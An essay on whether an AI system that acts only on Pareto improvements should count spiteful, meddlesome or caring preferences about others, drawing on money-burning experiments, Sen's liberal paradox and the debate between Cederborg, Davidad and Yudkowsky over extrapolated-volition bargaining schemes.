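Carl is now the only person blocking Y. If an AI system isn't allowed to talk him out of his objection, it could instead decline to count it. This is called laundering, which means removing some preferences, usually antisocial ones, before comparing how people fare. The system would need a rule for which preferences about other people count, and it can't get that rule from the facts about Y.

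### Five kinds of preference about others

A good first test is whether Carl's preference would remain if Dana's situation had no effect on his own life. If she would use her gains to outbid him for the house he rents, he is objecting to the loss of his home, and he would not object if she were buying in another country. A system should count that loss like any other.

*A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) discusses a harder example from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A white applicant to a law school may favour excluding black applicants because this improves his own chances, which Dworkin calls a personal preference. Or he may favour it out of contempt for black people, which Dworkin calls an external preference. If he stopped wanting to study law, he would lose the personal preference but keep the external one.

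The question distinguishes rivalry from other motives, but preferences based on malice and preferences based on love can both remain after it is asked. To tell those two apart, the system also has to find out what would satisfy the person.

| Kind | What Carl might think about Dana's gain | Does it remain if her gain can't affect him? | What would satisfy him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | "I'm glad for her" | Yes | Dana doing well |
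| Moral conviction | "Nobody should get rich that way" | Yes | A fair procedure, even if he lost by it |
| Envy | "Why should she have more than me?" | Sometimes, but he may stop comparing | Having as much as she does |
| Meddling | "She'll only spend it on drink" | Yes | Dana living as he thinks she should |
| Spite | "I want her to have less" | Yes | Only Dana being worse off |

Carl's figures represent spite, because he loses half a unit for each unit Dana gains, no matter how much he gains himself or how she gets it. With a real person, the system would have to establish spite from evidence, and few people describe themselves as spiteful.

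### Paying to destroy other people's money

Economists test for spite by letting people destroy, or "burn", one another's money. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) put 116 people, mostly students, into groups of four. The players won money by betting, and two in each group received extra money only because their surnames came first in the alphabet. By the final stage, these two had about £11 on average and the others about £6. Everyone could then burn the others' money anonymously, paying between 2p and 25p for each pound destroyed.

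Nobody could gain by burning other players' money, yet 62.5% of the players did it, and the average player lost 48.7% of her earnings to it. Much of the burning may have had motives other than spite. Most players burned the richest person's money at least as heavily as the next richest person's. Disadvantaged players also seemed to care whether someone had won money or been given it, while favoured players may have burned others' money because they expected others to burn theirs.

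Some players may have misunderstood the game. Among those who seemed to understand it, 67% were burners without a spoken explanation and 58% with one. Zizzo and Oswald also raised negative balances to zero, so a player who expected to lose everything could burn for free, but they found that burners went bankrupt about as often as other players.

Another experiment, Zizzo's *Fear the Evil Eye*, carried out only one player's decision, and picked that player at random after everyone had decided. This removes most of the reason to retaliate in advance, because if a player's own decision is carried out, nobody else's can lose them money. Almost half the players still burned other players' money, and they eliminated about 23% of the others' earnings.

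In *The pleasure of being nasty* (2009), Abbink and Sadrieh tried to remove every ordinary motive for harming another person. Two players each received some money and decided at the same time how much of the other's to destroy. Destroying money did not enrich anyone, punish wrongdoing or reduce inequality. When players could hide what they did behind random losses, they destroyed money in almost 40% of decisions. When destruction was open, it soon disappeared, which the economists attributed to fear of retaliation (quoted in Improbable Research, *The pleasure of being nasty*, 2016).

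More recent evidence points to a different motive, reciprocity. Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025), in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, gave 300 Czech and Slovak students 60 Czech crowns each (about €2.30) and let them burn half of a partner's money at no cost. In this standard game, 8.6% did so. The students also decided whether they would burn if their partner had burned, and whether they would if their partner had not. They could also burn the money of a richer partner who had no decision to make.

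| Type | Behaviour | Share of students |
|---|---|---|
| Nice | Never burns | 45.3% |
| Reciprocal | Burns only in response to burning | 45% |
| Averse to inequality | Responds in kind, and also burns the richer, inactive partner | 6% |
| Spiteful | Always burns | 1.7% |
| Inconsistent | No clear pattern | 2% |

The choice about an inactive partner is a close laboratory equivalent of the question about Carl, because that partner can do nothing to the person deciding. Only about five of the 300 students were spiteful by this measure. Even among those who burned in the standard game, only 19.2% were spiteful, while 57.7% were reciprocal. Staněk and colleagues also found no significant difference between hidden and open burning. In an earlier study, 25% had burned in secret and 10% in the open, and their experiment had a 93% chance of detecting an effect that large.

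The 1.7% figure is not a reliable estimate for people in general. The students were anonymous to one another and had little at stake, whereas Carl may have disliked Dana for years. Burning was free, so a purely selfish student had no reason to choose either way. The spiteful type also includes people who only want to come out ahead. In earlier studies, the share of burners ranged from under one in ten to almost half.

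Still, these results matter for a Pareto rule in two ways. First, if Carl objects because he expects Dana to harm him, the system should reassure or protect him, not filter out his objection. Second, real spite can block many changes even if it is rare. If 1.7% of people are spiteful and a change affects 100 people chosen at random, the chance that at least one is spiteful is 1 − 0.983^100, or about 82%.

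### What laundering does to Y

If the system ignores Carl's dislike of Dana's gains, only his own gains remain, which are 1 from X and 2 from Y.

| Person | Change X | Change Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, with the best-supported probabilities | −1 | +1.5 |
| Ben, with β = 1 | −2 | +1 |
| Carl, with spite removed | +1 | +2 |
| Dana | +1 | +6 |
| Pareto test | Fails | Passes |

Y now passes even the strict form of the test, but only with all three corrections. Without the other two, Ana would still object at −3 and Ben at −0.5.

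Correcting Carl's beliefs could not have produced this result, since he had the facts right. Reflection might have, but he could just as easily have thought it over and decided that he was right to resent Dana. Correcting Ana or Ben can arguably be justified by something they want, such as a thing that works or a plan they made, but the standard used to correct Carl comes from whoever designed the system.

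### The arguments for leaving spite out

Most of the arguments for laundering began as criticisms of utilitarianism. Chang recounts Bernard Williams's case of a majority so prejudiced that they find the mere presence of a small minority very disagreeable. If the majority's discomfort counts and the majority is large enough, removing the minority increases total satisfaction. The utilitarian R. M. Hare replied that no real Nazis hated intensely enough for this to happen. Chang answers that the hatred need not be so intense if there are enough haters, and that prejudice could also change the outcome of everyday decisions about immigration or trade.

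A Pareto rule forbids the removal, because the minority would be worse off. But if prejudiced preferences count, a single prejudiced member of the majority can block any improvement in the minority's lives. Thomas Cederborg has argued that hostile people could exploit such a rule when the AI is powerful.

The economist John Harsanyi wanted utilitarians to respect people's own preferences, and in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* he relies on informed preferences to correct factual errors. According to Chang, Harsanyi dealt with hostility separately, by excluding "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" from what society should try to satisfy. He thought our obligations to other people rest on goodwill, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help him hurt another. In his view, someone who bears malice remains a member of the moral community, but his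 malicious preferences don't count.

If the system withholds 6 units from Dana only because of Carl's ill will, it is serving that ill will at her expense, even if Carl is only asking for things to be left as they are and not for help in hurting anyone. This seems to be enough for Harsanyi's argument to apply.

Dworkin objects to all external preferences, kind or hostile, and calls counting them "a form of double counting". Suppose two applicants want the last place at a law school equally, and three people with nothing at stake prefer one of them because of his race. If everyone's preference counts, the favoured applicant has four preferences in his favour and his rival has one. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out the three bystanders undercounts them. Chang thinks the charge of double counting assumes what it is meant to prove, and notes that Dworkin later said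 he meant the phrase to summarise his argument, not to make it.

Dworkin's underlying argument is that utilitarians give everyone's preferences equal weight, so they can't be neutral about a Nazi's preference that Jewish people should have less because of who they are. This argument applies better to a Pareto test than the charge of double counting does, because the test doesn't add preferences together. A Pareto rule protects everyone equally against loss, and Carl would be using his protection to keep Dana from gaining.

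Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, points out that a theory based on utility alone can't distinguish a starving person's satisfaction at being fed from his satisfaction at indulging his sadism. Many philosophers respond by giving potential victims rights. Goodin thinks this abandons preferences too early, because a preference is more than its place in a ranking, and we can examine what underlies it. He proposes "input filters" that exclude some preferences before anyone combines the rest. As Chang explains, Goodin thinks that choosing to decide by people's preferences already affects which preferences can count.

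A developer might prefer to discount spite rather than ignore it. If the system gives Carl's spite a quarter of its weight, he loses 0.125 for each unit Dana gains, and Y is worth 2 − 0.125 × 6 = +1.25 to him. But he would regain his veto if Dana stood to gain more than 16 units. Chang similarly argues that under utilitarianism, enough haters can outweigh their victims however steeply the theory discounts hatred.

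### Who decides that it is spite

Carl may say that he has nothing against Dana but thinks it unfair for her to get three times as much as he does. A system that classifies his objection as spite takes a side in a dispute about fair shares. People's views of fairness also depend on their position. Zizzo (2016), in *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory*, found that arbitrarily disadvantaged players targeted money that others had received arbitrarily, while the favoured players did not care how anyone had obtained their money. A filter written by favoured people might therefore classify a preference as spite when disadvantaged people see it as a matter of justice.

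The system could ask Carl whether he would still object if he got the 6 and Dana got the 2. If he wouldn't, that suggests his principle isn't his real reason for objecting. It doesn't prove this, since people can sincerely believe in principles that favour them.

Drawing a line between spite and justice is a moral judgement, and so is deciding not to draw one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that expected utility theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable. A system can calculate equally well with −1 or +2 for Carl. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards that suit their social roles and that the people concerned have negotiated and agreed on. Under that approach, Carl and Dana could discuss a rule against counting spite before either knew whom it would favour. When the evidence leaves doubt about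 whether a particular objection is spiteful, the system should probably count it, because a mistake would then be likely to forgo a gain rather than cause harm.

### Love and conscience

A filter that removes every external preference also removes a parent's concern for her child. Suppose a mother wants to give her daughter a kidney. The operation itself leaves the mother 3 units worse off and the daughter 10 units better off, and the mother gains half a unit for each unit her daughter gains. The donation is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 3 = +2 to the mother. If the system ignores her concern for her daughter, it counts her as 3 units worse off, and a Pareto rule would forbid a donation that both of them want. Treating her love as a form of self-interest doesn't solve the problem because, as Harsanyi says, parents who make sacrifices for their children do it mainly for the children's happiness,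 not for their own pleasure.

Moral convictions raise the same difficulty. Chang gives the example of environmentalists who recycle out of conviction. A planner who ignored the satisfaction they get from recycling would see their effort as pure waste and have a reason to make them recycle less. Chang would count moral convictions about how a person lives her own life, but not those about how others live theirs. For example, a woman's wish not to come across pornography in the street would count, but her wish that nobody else read it at home would not.

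Another solution is to remove only antisocial preferences, as Harsanyi originally did. Dworkin would object that caring about others can also be unfair, as when a white man is pleased when anyone succeeds but more pleased when other white people do. Harsanyi later agreed with Dworkin that all external preferences should be removed.

In a Pareto test, however, there is a better case for treating care and spite differently. Let g_i be what person i gains for herself, and let a_ij be the weight she gives to person j's gain. She then values a change at

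V_i = g_i + Σ a_ij × g_j,

where the sum runs over everyone else. The mother's weight on her daughter is +0.5, and Carl's weight on Dana is −0.5. If nobody loses personally and nobody's weights are negative, no V_i can be negative. Care of this kind therefore never blocks a change that harms no one, though it can lead someone to accept a sacrifice. Only negative weights can add a veto to such a change. The white man's partiality does no damage here unless he also wants other groups to stay behind, and that wish would give him a negative weight.

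### Whether the verdict is still Carl's

Once the system has laundered Carl's preferences, it reports that he gains 2 from Y, while he insists that he loses by it. He can't correct the report by repeating that he dislikes Dana's gains, because the system has already recorded that dislike and excluded it as irrelevant. Carl loses more control than Ana did, since she could dispute the evidence.

Chang would reply that people have authority over their own lives, as Mill argued, and not over other people's. Carl can refuse 2 units for himself, but he has no comparable right to refuse 6 on Dana's behalf. That seems right, but Carl's feelings are part of his own life. If Dana's good fortune keeps him awake, he suffers a harm that the laundered figure leaves out.

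The system could separate distress from bare preference. Suppose 0.2 of Carl's half unit is distress and the other 0.3 is a bare preference that Dana have less. If only the distress counts, Y is worth 2 − 0.2 × 6 = +0.8 to him and still passes. If the distress were 0.4, Y would be worth −0.4 and would fail. Williams suggested that a utilitarian should ignore even distress if it comes only from views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. Applying this seems harsh in a test that is supposed to protect everyone. But if distress always counts, Carl has a reason to hold on to his resentment.

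To be honest with Carl, the system should at least record his −1 beside the laundered +2 and tell him that it gave his objection no weight. Paying him to agree would avoid overruling him, but it would raise other problems.

### The prude, the lewd and one book

Meddlesome preferences can remain a problem even when everyone agrees. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) assumes that some choices belong to one person alone, such as whether she sleeps on her back or her belly, even if most people would prefer that she chose differently. He shows that protecting even a few such choices can conflict with the Pareto principle.

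Amartya Sen's example involves a prude, a lewd man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would rather not read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would like to read it, but he would get more pleasure from the thought of the prude having to.

| Who reads the book | Prude, all preferences | Lewd man, all preferences | Prude, own reading only | Lewd man, own reading only |
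|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The prude | −2 | +5 | −2 | 0 |
| The lewd man | −5 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

If each man decides about his own reading, the lewd man reading the book is better than nobody reading it, and nobody reading it is better than the prude reading it. But both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man (−2 against −5 for the prude, and +5 against +2 for the lewd man), so by the Pareto principle, the prude reading it is better than the lewd man reading it. These three judgements form a cycle, so every outcome is worse than one of the others.

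For an AI system with a fixed baseline, the result depends on who has the book at that baseline. If nobody is reading it, the prude can veto the lewd man reading it. If the lewd man already has it, the system could take it from him and give it to the prude, and both would count as better off.

Some remedies change the preferences that count, and others change the rule.

| Remedy | What it changes | Who reads the book |
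|---|---|---|
| Remove external preferences | The preferences | The lewd man |
| Limit the theory to people without such preferences | The preferences | The case does not arise |
| Waive the Pareto principle in such cases (Sen) | The rule | The lewd man |
| Let individual rights constrain every social choice (Robert Nozick) | The rule | The lewd man |
| Always follow the Pareto principle | The rule | The prude or nobody, since the principle rules out only the lewd man |
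| Let people trade their rights (Allan Gibbard) | The rule | The prude, if both agree to the trade |

Laundering works here because both men do best if the lewd man reads the book, when only the figures for each man's own reading are counted. Limiting the theory to people without meddlesome preferences also avoids the conflict, but an AI system can't choose whom it serves on that basis.

Gibbard's solution lets people give up the right to choose their own reading. The two men could sign a contract under which the prude reads the book and the lewd man doesn't. Sen objects that this always sacrifices the personal right and never the Pareto principle. Chang replies that it does so only for people who care more about the other man's reading than about their own. Sen also doubts that the lewd man could make sure the prude read the book. Chang calls this a practical problem that has no bearing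 on whether the trade would be good. An AI system could solve it by monitoring the prude's reading, but few liberals would accept that intrusion on his privacy.

Sen's most interesting reply is that one of the men might refuse to trade because he believes in minding his own business. Chang accepts this, but says the two men would then no longer agree that the prude should read the book, so there would be no unanimous preference to violate. This gives the man the final say on whether his meddling preference counts, which respects him more than filtering it out for him would.

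Chang therefore applies the Pareto principle to all of people's preferences, and excludes hostile and meddlesome ones only when people disagree and somebody must decide between them. Because Carl and Dana disagree about Y, a system following Chang's approach could favour Y because Carl's spite deserves no weight, but it could not call Y a Pareto improvement. A developer who had promised to act only when nobody objected would have to break that promise to carry out Y.

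## Hostile preferences when a powerful AI may act only if nobody loses

Carl's veto deprives Dana of 6 units. A system that decides how billions of people live would affect people far more hostile than Carl, and their vetoes would deprive others of far more. Thomas Cederborg, who studies what would happen if developers succeeded in giving an AI the goals they intended, argues that some well-known proposals give power to these people. The dispute began with a version of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what humanity would want with more knowledge and reflection.

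### A parliament with a random dictator

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "moral parliament" for a person who isn't sure which moral theory is right. Delegates for each theory bargain over what the person should do, as if a randomly drawn vote would decide if they failed to agree. A theory with 10% of the votes would then have a 10% chance of getting its way. Yudkowsky borrowed this procedure for extrapolated volition, but with delegates representing people instead of theories.

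The random draw protects minorities. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg imagines an AI that always carries out the option that wins a majority vote, and a united majority of 51% who would mildly like the AI to hurt the other 49%. They are certain to win, so they have no reason to hold back. With a random draw, they face a 49% chance that someone from the minority will decide everything and ignore what they want. They would give up the cruelty to avoid that. Arbital describes a related advantage: delegates can spend most of their influence on the questions they care about most. Animal rights activists would not need to control the AI to protect animals, because few other people would care much about hurting them.

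But the same draw rewards anyone who wants other people to suffer. Yudkowsky gives an example in which 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Suppose the other 99% agree on a heaven worth +1 to each of them. If the talks fail, each of the 99% can expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

This is slightly worse than getting nothing, so they would let the 1% use all the world's resources freely in return for a promise not to create the hell. How much they would give up depends on how much harm the 1% want to do.

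| What the 1% would do to each other person if they could decide | What each other person expects if the talks fail | The most each would give up for a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them with nothing (0) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Hurt them somewhat (−10) | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Hurt them badly (−50) | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Create the hell (−100) | −0.01 | 1.01 |

People who are merely selfish can extract 1% of the heaven, equal to their share of the population, but people who want the hell can extract all of the heaven. More generally, if the hell is k times as bad as the heaven is good, the haters can take all of the heaven once they make up more than 1/(1 + k) of the population. If k is a million, about 8,000 people out of 8 billion would be enough.

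If the hell were worse, they could demand actual suffering. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg describes a few fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt them as much as possible. The fanatics would give up a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. If the maximum is −1,000 and the fanatics are 1% of the population, the heretics can expect 0.99 − 10 = −9.01 without a deal, so they would do better to vote for their own punishment if it was no worse than −9.

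The haters could not bluff, because the delegates represent what people really want. Yudkowsky's example also depends on "negative skew", his term for the same resources being able to produce far more suffering than happiness. If the worst an AI could do to people were only as bad as the best was good, the 99% would expect 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and the haters could extract only 2%. But nobody knows how much suffering a powerful AI could produce, relative to happiness, if it put all its ingenuity into hurting someone, and it seems unwise to rely on that ratio being low.

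This problem hardly arises in Bostrom's original parliament, where the delegates represent one person's moral theories. Those theories may conflict over what to do, but they rarely treat thwarting another theory as a good in itself, whereas in any large population some people want to hurt others.

In a note added to Arbital's article in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the criticism and called it more than sufficient reason not to let delegates bargain from a random-dictator baseline. He also wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot the flaw, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement the proposal.

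A better procedure is hard to find. Removing the random draw brings back the 51% majority. A designer could instead add up everyone's preferences, after rescaling them so that each person's values have the same variance across the available options. Cederborg points out that this favours anyone who wants one option and considers all the others equally bad. If there are N options and such a person values his favourite at 1 and the rest at 0, the variance is about 1/N. Rescaling it to 1 stretches the gap between his favourite and everything else to about √N, which is 1,000 with a million options. For someone whose values are spread evenly between the worst option and the best, the gap between those two is only √12 ≈ 3.5. The single-minded person would therefore outvote about 289 such people, even if they all thought his favourite was the worst option. A powerful AI would have vastly more than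 a million options, so he could outvote everyone.

### Davidad's constraint

Davidad had also planned to use a random dictator. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, he argues that whoever uses AI to change the world has a duty to look for plans that come very near to making every citizen better off, and to do so fairly. Citizens should gain both "by their own lights" and from "a depersonalized well-being perspective". The first standard relies on people's preferences, and the second is close to personal good. He proposed choosing a plan by Nash bargaining, with the random dictator as the fallback. Nash bargaining usually means picking the option with the highest product of everyone's gains over the fallback.

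Cederborg objected in the comments that a tiny number of fanatics could dominate such a negotiation. Davidad replied that the random dictator should only be able to choose among Pareto improvements over a world with no superintelligence. This would rule out hurting heretics, because that would leave them worse off than if nobody had built the AI.

This solves the problem of extortion. A hostile dictator can now make things no worse for anyone than a world without superintelligence, which we value at 0. Everyone else can expect at least 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99 without a deal, so the most they would give up is 0.01. This figure stays the same however terrible a hell the dictator would have liked to create.

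### Why no change might pass

Cederborg agreed that the constraint would protect heretics from punishment. But he replied that it would also rule out everything else, because some people consider punishing heretics a moral duty and would regard any AI that neglected this duty as evil.

Two people can be enough to rule out every plan for the AI. Bob thinks a world run by an AI that leaves Dave unpunished is worse than a world without the AI, and nothing he could receive would change his mind. Dave doesn't want to be punished. A plan that includes punishing Dave makes him worse off than he would be without the AI, and any other plan makes Bob worse off by his own preferences. This is true even of a plan that cures every disease and has no other effect on Bob or Dave.

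Cederborg's second pair, Gregg and Jeff, belong to different religions. Each is deeply committed to hurting heretics, and everybody is a heretic to at least one of them. Anything that improves anyone's life therefore makes Gregg or Jeff worse off. Cederborg thinks this pair could block every change even if the baseline were a world in which everyone felt as if they were on fire. He admits that people so extreme would be rare.

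The example of Bob relies on less unusual views. Many people think that anyone who can prevent or punish a terrible wrong has a duty to do so, as a police officer does when a gunman opens fire. Many would also think badly of an officer who stood by. Many care who runs the world, regardless of what they personally gain from it. Cederborg argues that Bob simply combines these attitudes with the old belief that heretics deserve to suffer.

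The combination can be very rare and still matter. If one person in a billion is like Bob, we would expect eight such people in a population of 8 billion, and the chance that there are none is about 1 in 3,000. Even if only one in 10 billion is like Bob, there is about a 55% chance that at least one exists.

We could avoid the problem by testing a plan against fewer people, but this would leave the others unprotected. Cederborg considers a test that covers only two people. One is a milder Bob, who regards half of humanity as heretics and will accept an AI that punishes them. The other is an altruist who wants people's lives to go better on average. Suppose a plan makes the heretics worse off by 8 and the other half of humanity better off by 10. The average rises by 1, so the altruist approves. Bob approves too, and the plan passes because the test doesn't cover the heretics.

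The argument defeats a rule that forbids any plan to which someone objects in this way. It may not defeat Davidad's proposal, because he asks for plans "as close as possible" to a fair Pareto improvement. But if no plan meets the condition exactly, someone has to decide which shortfalls matter least. A plan that ignores Bob's wish to see Dave punished and a plan that ignores Dave's wish to escape punishment each disappoint one person in 8 billion. Most of us would readily choose the first, but counting the people who object doesn't justify that choice.

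### The price of spite

One commenter who debated Cederborg thought he had given up on Pareto improvements too quickly. In the commenter's example, nine heretics and one fanatic have a cake each, and a machine can make 20 more. Each heretic cares only about getting cake himself and not being tortured. The fanatic gains one unit of utility for each cake he gets and loses one for each cake a heretic gets. He would also enjoy seeing the heretics tortured, but they would veto that. If the fanatic gets 11 of the new cakes and each heretic gets one, everyone is better off, because the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2 and each heretic gains 1.

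The commenter acknowledged that this division wasn't especially fair. The fanatic is a tenth of the group and gets 55% of the new cake. An equal split, with two cakes each, would be worth 2 − 18 = −16 to him, so he would veto it. But he can be bought off, and the commenter thinks most real fanatics can be too, since fanatics and heretics already trade with each other.

The same approach works for Carl. After the corrections to Ana's beliefs and Ben's present bias, only he objects to Y, which would bring him 2 and Dana 6. Suppose he loses w for each unit that Dana gains, and that Dana can pay him t units out of her gain. For the sake of the calculation, a unit that Dana gives up must be worth one unit to Carl, which is an assumption the Pareto test itself does not need. Carl accepts the deal if

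2 + t − w × (6 − t) ≥ 0, so t ≥ (6w − 2)/(1 + w).

If w is 1/3 or less, he accepts Y without payment. If w is higher, Dana has to pay, and the smallest sufficient payment, t, leaves her with 6 − t = 8/(1 + w).

| Carl's loss for each unit Dana gains (w) | Smallest payment from Dana | What Carl receives in total | What Dana keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.5 (as in the example) | 0.67 | 2.67 | 5.33 |
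| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| 10 | 5.27 | 7.27 | 0.73 |

Dana always keeps something, so a deal exists for any finite w. Ana and Ben still gain, and Carl breaks even at the smallest payment, so Y passes the weak form of the test. Carl's −1 therefore need not stop Y, even if the system counts all of his spite.

But the more Carl resents Dana, the more he receives. If w were 2 instead of 0.5, his payment would be five times as large. If the system relies on what he tells it, he therefore has a reason to exaggerate his resentment. Measuring his resentment accurately would remove this incentive, but he might still benefit from staying resentful. Laundering his preferences would give Dana the full 6 and avoid rewarding his resentment, but it would also overrule him.

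This is still much better for Dana than the parliament with a random dictator, where a hostile person could make others give up what they already had, or even accept harm. Under Davidad's constraint, Carl can take most of what Dana would have gained from Y, but he can't leave her worse off than when she started.

The compensation required rises quickly when many people are spiteful. Suppose ten people each lose 0.5 for each unit Dana gains, and get nothing from Y directly. If Dana keeps d, each needs 0.5 × d in compensation, or 5d in total, so she can keep only 1 of her 6 units. With 100 such people, she keeps about 0.12.

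Two people who resent each other may be unable to divide a gain so that both benefit, even though their resentment is finite. Suppose Gregg and Jeff each lose 2 for each unit the other gains, and gain 2 for each unit the other loses. Gregg benefits only if he gains more than twice as much as Jeff, and Jeff only if he gains more than twice as much as Gregg, so no division of a gain can benefit both. But if an AI system destroyed one unit belonging to each of them, each would lose 1 of his own and gain 2 from the other's loss. The destruction would pass a Pareto test based on all their preferences, but it would fail Davidad's second standard because both men's well-being would fall.

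Payment also works less well when the objection is to the AI itself. Dana can placate Carl by taking a smaller gain, but no similar compromise is available with Bob, because an AI can't partly exist. Suppose that Bob, like the actors in Drexler's model, values what he owns by its natural logarithm, and that an AI that spares Dave makes him worse off by 10 on this scale. To be compensated, he would need e^10, or about 22,000, times his present wealth, which might be possible after very rapid growth. If the loss were 30, he would need about 10 trillion times his present wealth. Even a finite objection can therefore be decisive if compensating Bob would take more wealth than the AI can provide.

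No compensation would persuade Cederborg's Bob to agree. Most people would also refuse some trades whatever they were offered, so this alone doesn't make him a fanatic. A mother would not let a stranger torture her child in exchange for a galaxy, and we would think less of her if she did. Bob's refusal is objectionable because of what he refuses to allow, which is not part of the Pareto test.

### Whether hatred would survive reflection

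Coherent extrapolated volition would use Bob's extrapolated preferences, and the commenter gave several reasons why these might differ from his present ones. Heretics already go unpunished in the baseline, so that cannot be what makes the AI worse. If there were no heretics, Bob would not object to the AI, so his objection may only be a means to something else he wants. And someone who learned how the universe really works might conclude that heresy means nothing.

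Cederborg replied that Bob objects to an unethical AI controlling the world, that he objects to this for its own sake, and that it doesn't happen in the baseline. Learning more about the universe might change the minds of most people like Bob, but even one who still objected would prevent the AI from acting.

The commenter put the chance that people like Bob would leave no Pareto improvements at 20%, which the commenter thought high enough to justify more research. The commenter also gave a 20% chance that Bob's views would not survive extrapolation, a 50% chance that some improvement is compatible with them, and an 80% chance that delegates with unlimited time and knowledge would find a clever solution. If these three possibilities were independent, the chance that none of them held would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 8%, well below 20%. The commenter warned that the figures were neither stable nor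 precise.

The most confident of these estimates is also the hardest to defend. As Cederborg points out, a clever system can find a Pareto improvement if one exists, but if one person demands something that another refuses, the system can only confirm that none exists. Delegates clever enough to get around the rules could also find a way to bring back the punishment of heretics.

The commenter suggested, for example, that the delegates might create an AI that was unable to punish Dave and therefore had no duty to. Bob sees deliberately building such an AI as no better than refusing to punish Dave. The commenter also suggested creating many AIs of roughly human ability, none of which would control the world. Cederborg answered that creating them would itself decide the world's future.

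Others have debated how much hostility people would keep after reflection, though not in connection with the Pareto test. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, a 2026 post, argues that much of dictators' cruelty comes from the need to stay in power. They crush rivals who would otherwise remove them, and would have little reason to do so if they were safe. A dictator who hated someone might keep that one person in torment, but probably wouldn't fill the universe with copies of that person to torture. The post's author is over 90% confident of this optimistic view in Putin's case.

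Several people disagreed in the comments. One thought that some people enjoy terrorising others for its own sake, and that a religious zealot might still want a hell after he had stopped believing in God, because he had come to see a world where the wicked suffer as just. Another commenter, in the discussion of a reply titled *many individual cevs are probably quite bad*, guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy even when under no pressure. The same commenter put the risk at about 10% for whoever ends up ruling the world, because sadistic people tend to seek power.

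Someone in that discussion also suggested that people might protect their hatred from reflection. A believer who feared losing his faith might ask the AI to make his beliefs permanent before he learned anything that could threaten them. Someone else thought this would be strange, especially for a person with a wise adviser. Participants disagreed in a similar way about a man who learns that his reasons for hating a group are false. He might keep the hatred because he enjoys feeling superior, or he might discover that this enjoyment also depended on the false belief that he was superior.

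All these estimates are guesses. Nobody has observed anyone reflecting under anything like these conditions, and the experiments in which students could burn one another's money measure only present behaviour. The optimists seem right that most hatred rests partly on fear or false beliefs, but this helps a Pareto rule much less than it helps other ways of combining preferences. According to the post about Putin, most people's ideal worlds would be good on the whole. But someone with such an ideal could still count it as a loss if an AI spared Dave, and under a Pareto rule that one loss would be enough to stop the AI.

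The result of reflection can depend on the procedure, so designers whose system cannot act until Bob's veto disappears will be tempted to keep adjusting the procedure. Cederborg thinks it would be a bad idea to look for a form of extrapolation that turns Bob into a safe person. The commenter conceded that Bob might be horrified by his own extrapolated views. If so, the present Bob would still refuse, and the system would be acting on an agreement he never gave.

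### Moving the baseline

The commenter eventually accepted that Cederborg's argument holds for the baseline Davidad had chosen. If the baseline is a world without superintelligence, switching on the AI makes Bob worse off, even if it then does nothing or bakes a single cake.

The commenter next suggested comparing each plan with what would happen if the AI already existed but took no action. Bob could then no longer object to the AI's existence, since it would exist either way. He would also have to consider that its builders, or somebody else, would probably try again with another system.

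Cederborg answered with a second Bob, who shares the first one's morality but thinks an unethical AI takes charge of the world only once it acts. This Bob therefore objects to every action under the new baseline too. The commenter found him less convincing than the first Bob. The second Bob does seem more contrived, but the argument works if even one such person exists.

Another disadvantage of the new baseline is that it protects people only from what the AI does once it exists, not from the decision to build it. A company could switch on a system that most people didn't want, treat the result as the status quo, and then promise never to make anyone worse off than that.

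Removing all hostile preferences would not guarantee a permitted plan either. Cederborg illustrates this with two followers of ancient Egyptian religion, Intef and Ahmose. Builders once took apart an older temple and used its stones for a newer one, which later fell into ruin. Intef believes that anyone who can use the stones to restore the older temple must do so, and Ahmose believes the same about the newer one. Neither wishes anyone harm, and an AI could easily satisfy either of them alone. But if each would rather have no AI than one that fails to restore the temple he thinks it must, no plan is acceptable to both.

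Filtering out spiteful preferences would leave both of these. The deadlock arises because both men care absolutely about the same stones, and a rule that gives everyone a veto provides no way to choose between two absolute claims. Ordinary politics avoids such deadlocks because it doesn't give everyone a veto. As Cederborg says, an economist who calls a policy a Pareto improvement has left out, without saying so, the people who want heretics to suffer, and nobody objects. An AI system that applied the test literally would have to include them.

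### A say over preferences about oneself

Cederborg suggests giving each person meaningful influence over which preferences about her the AI adopts. In one version, the AI counts a preference about a man called Steve only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve approves of counting it. Everyone else would have the same protection.

Under this rule, Carl's resentment of Dana would count only if Dana agreed, which she presumably wouldn't, so Y could go ahead without a payment. The mother who wants to give her daughter a kidney could still do so, because her preference is for her daughter's good. The prude's wish to keep *Lady Chatterley's Lover* from the lewd man would need the lewd man's approval. The results are much the same as with laundering, but the person whom a preference concerns decides whether it counts. This seems easier to defend than leaving the decision entirely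 to the system's designer.

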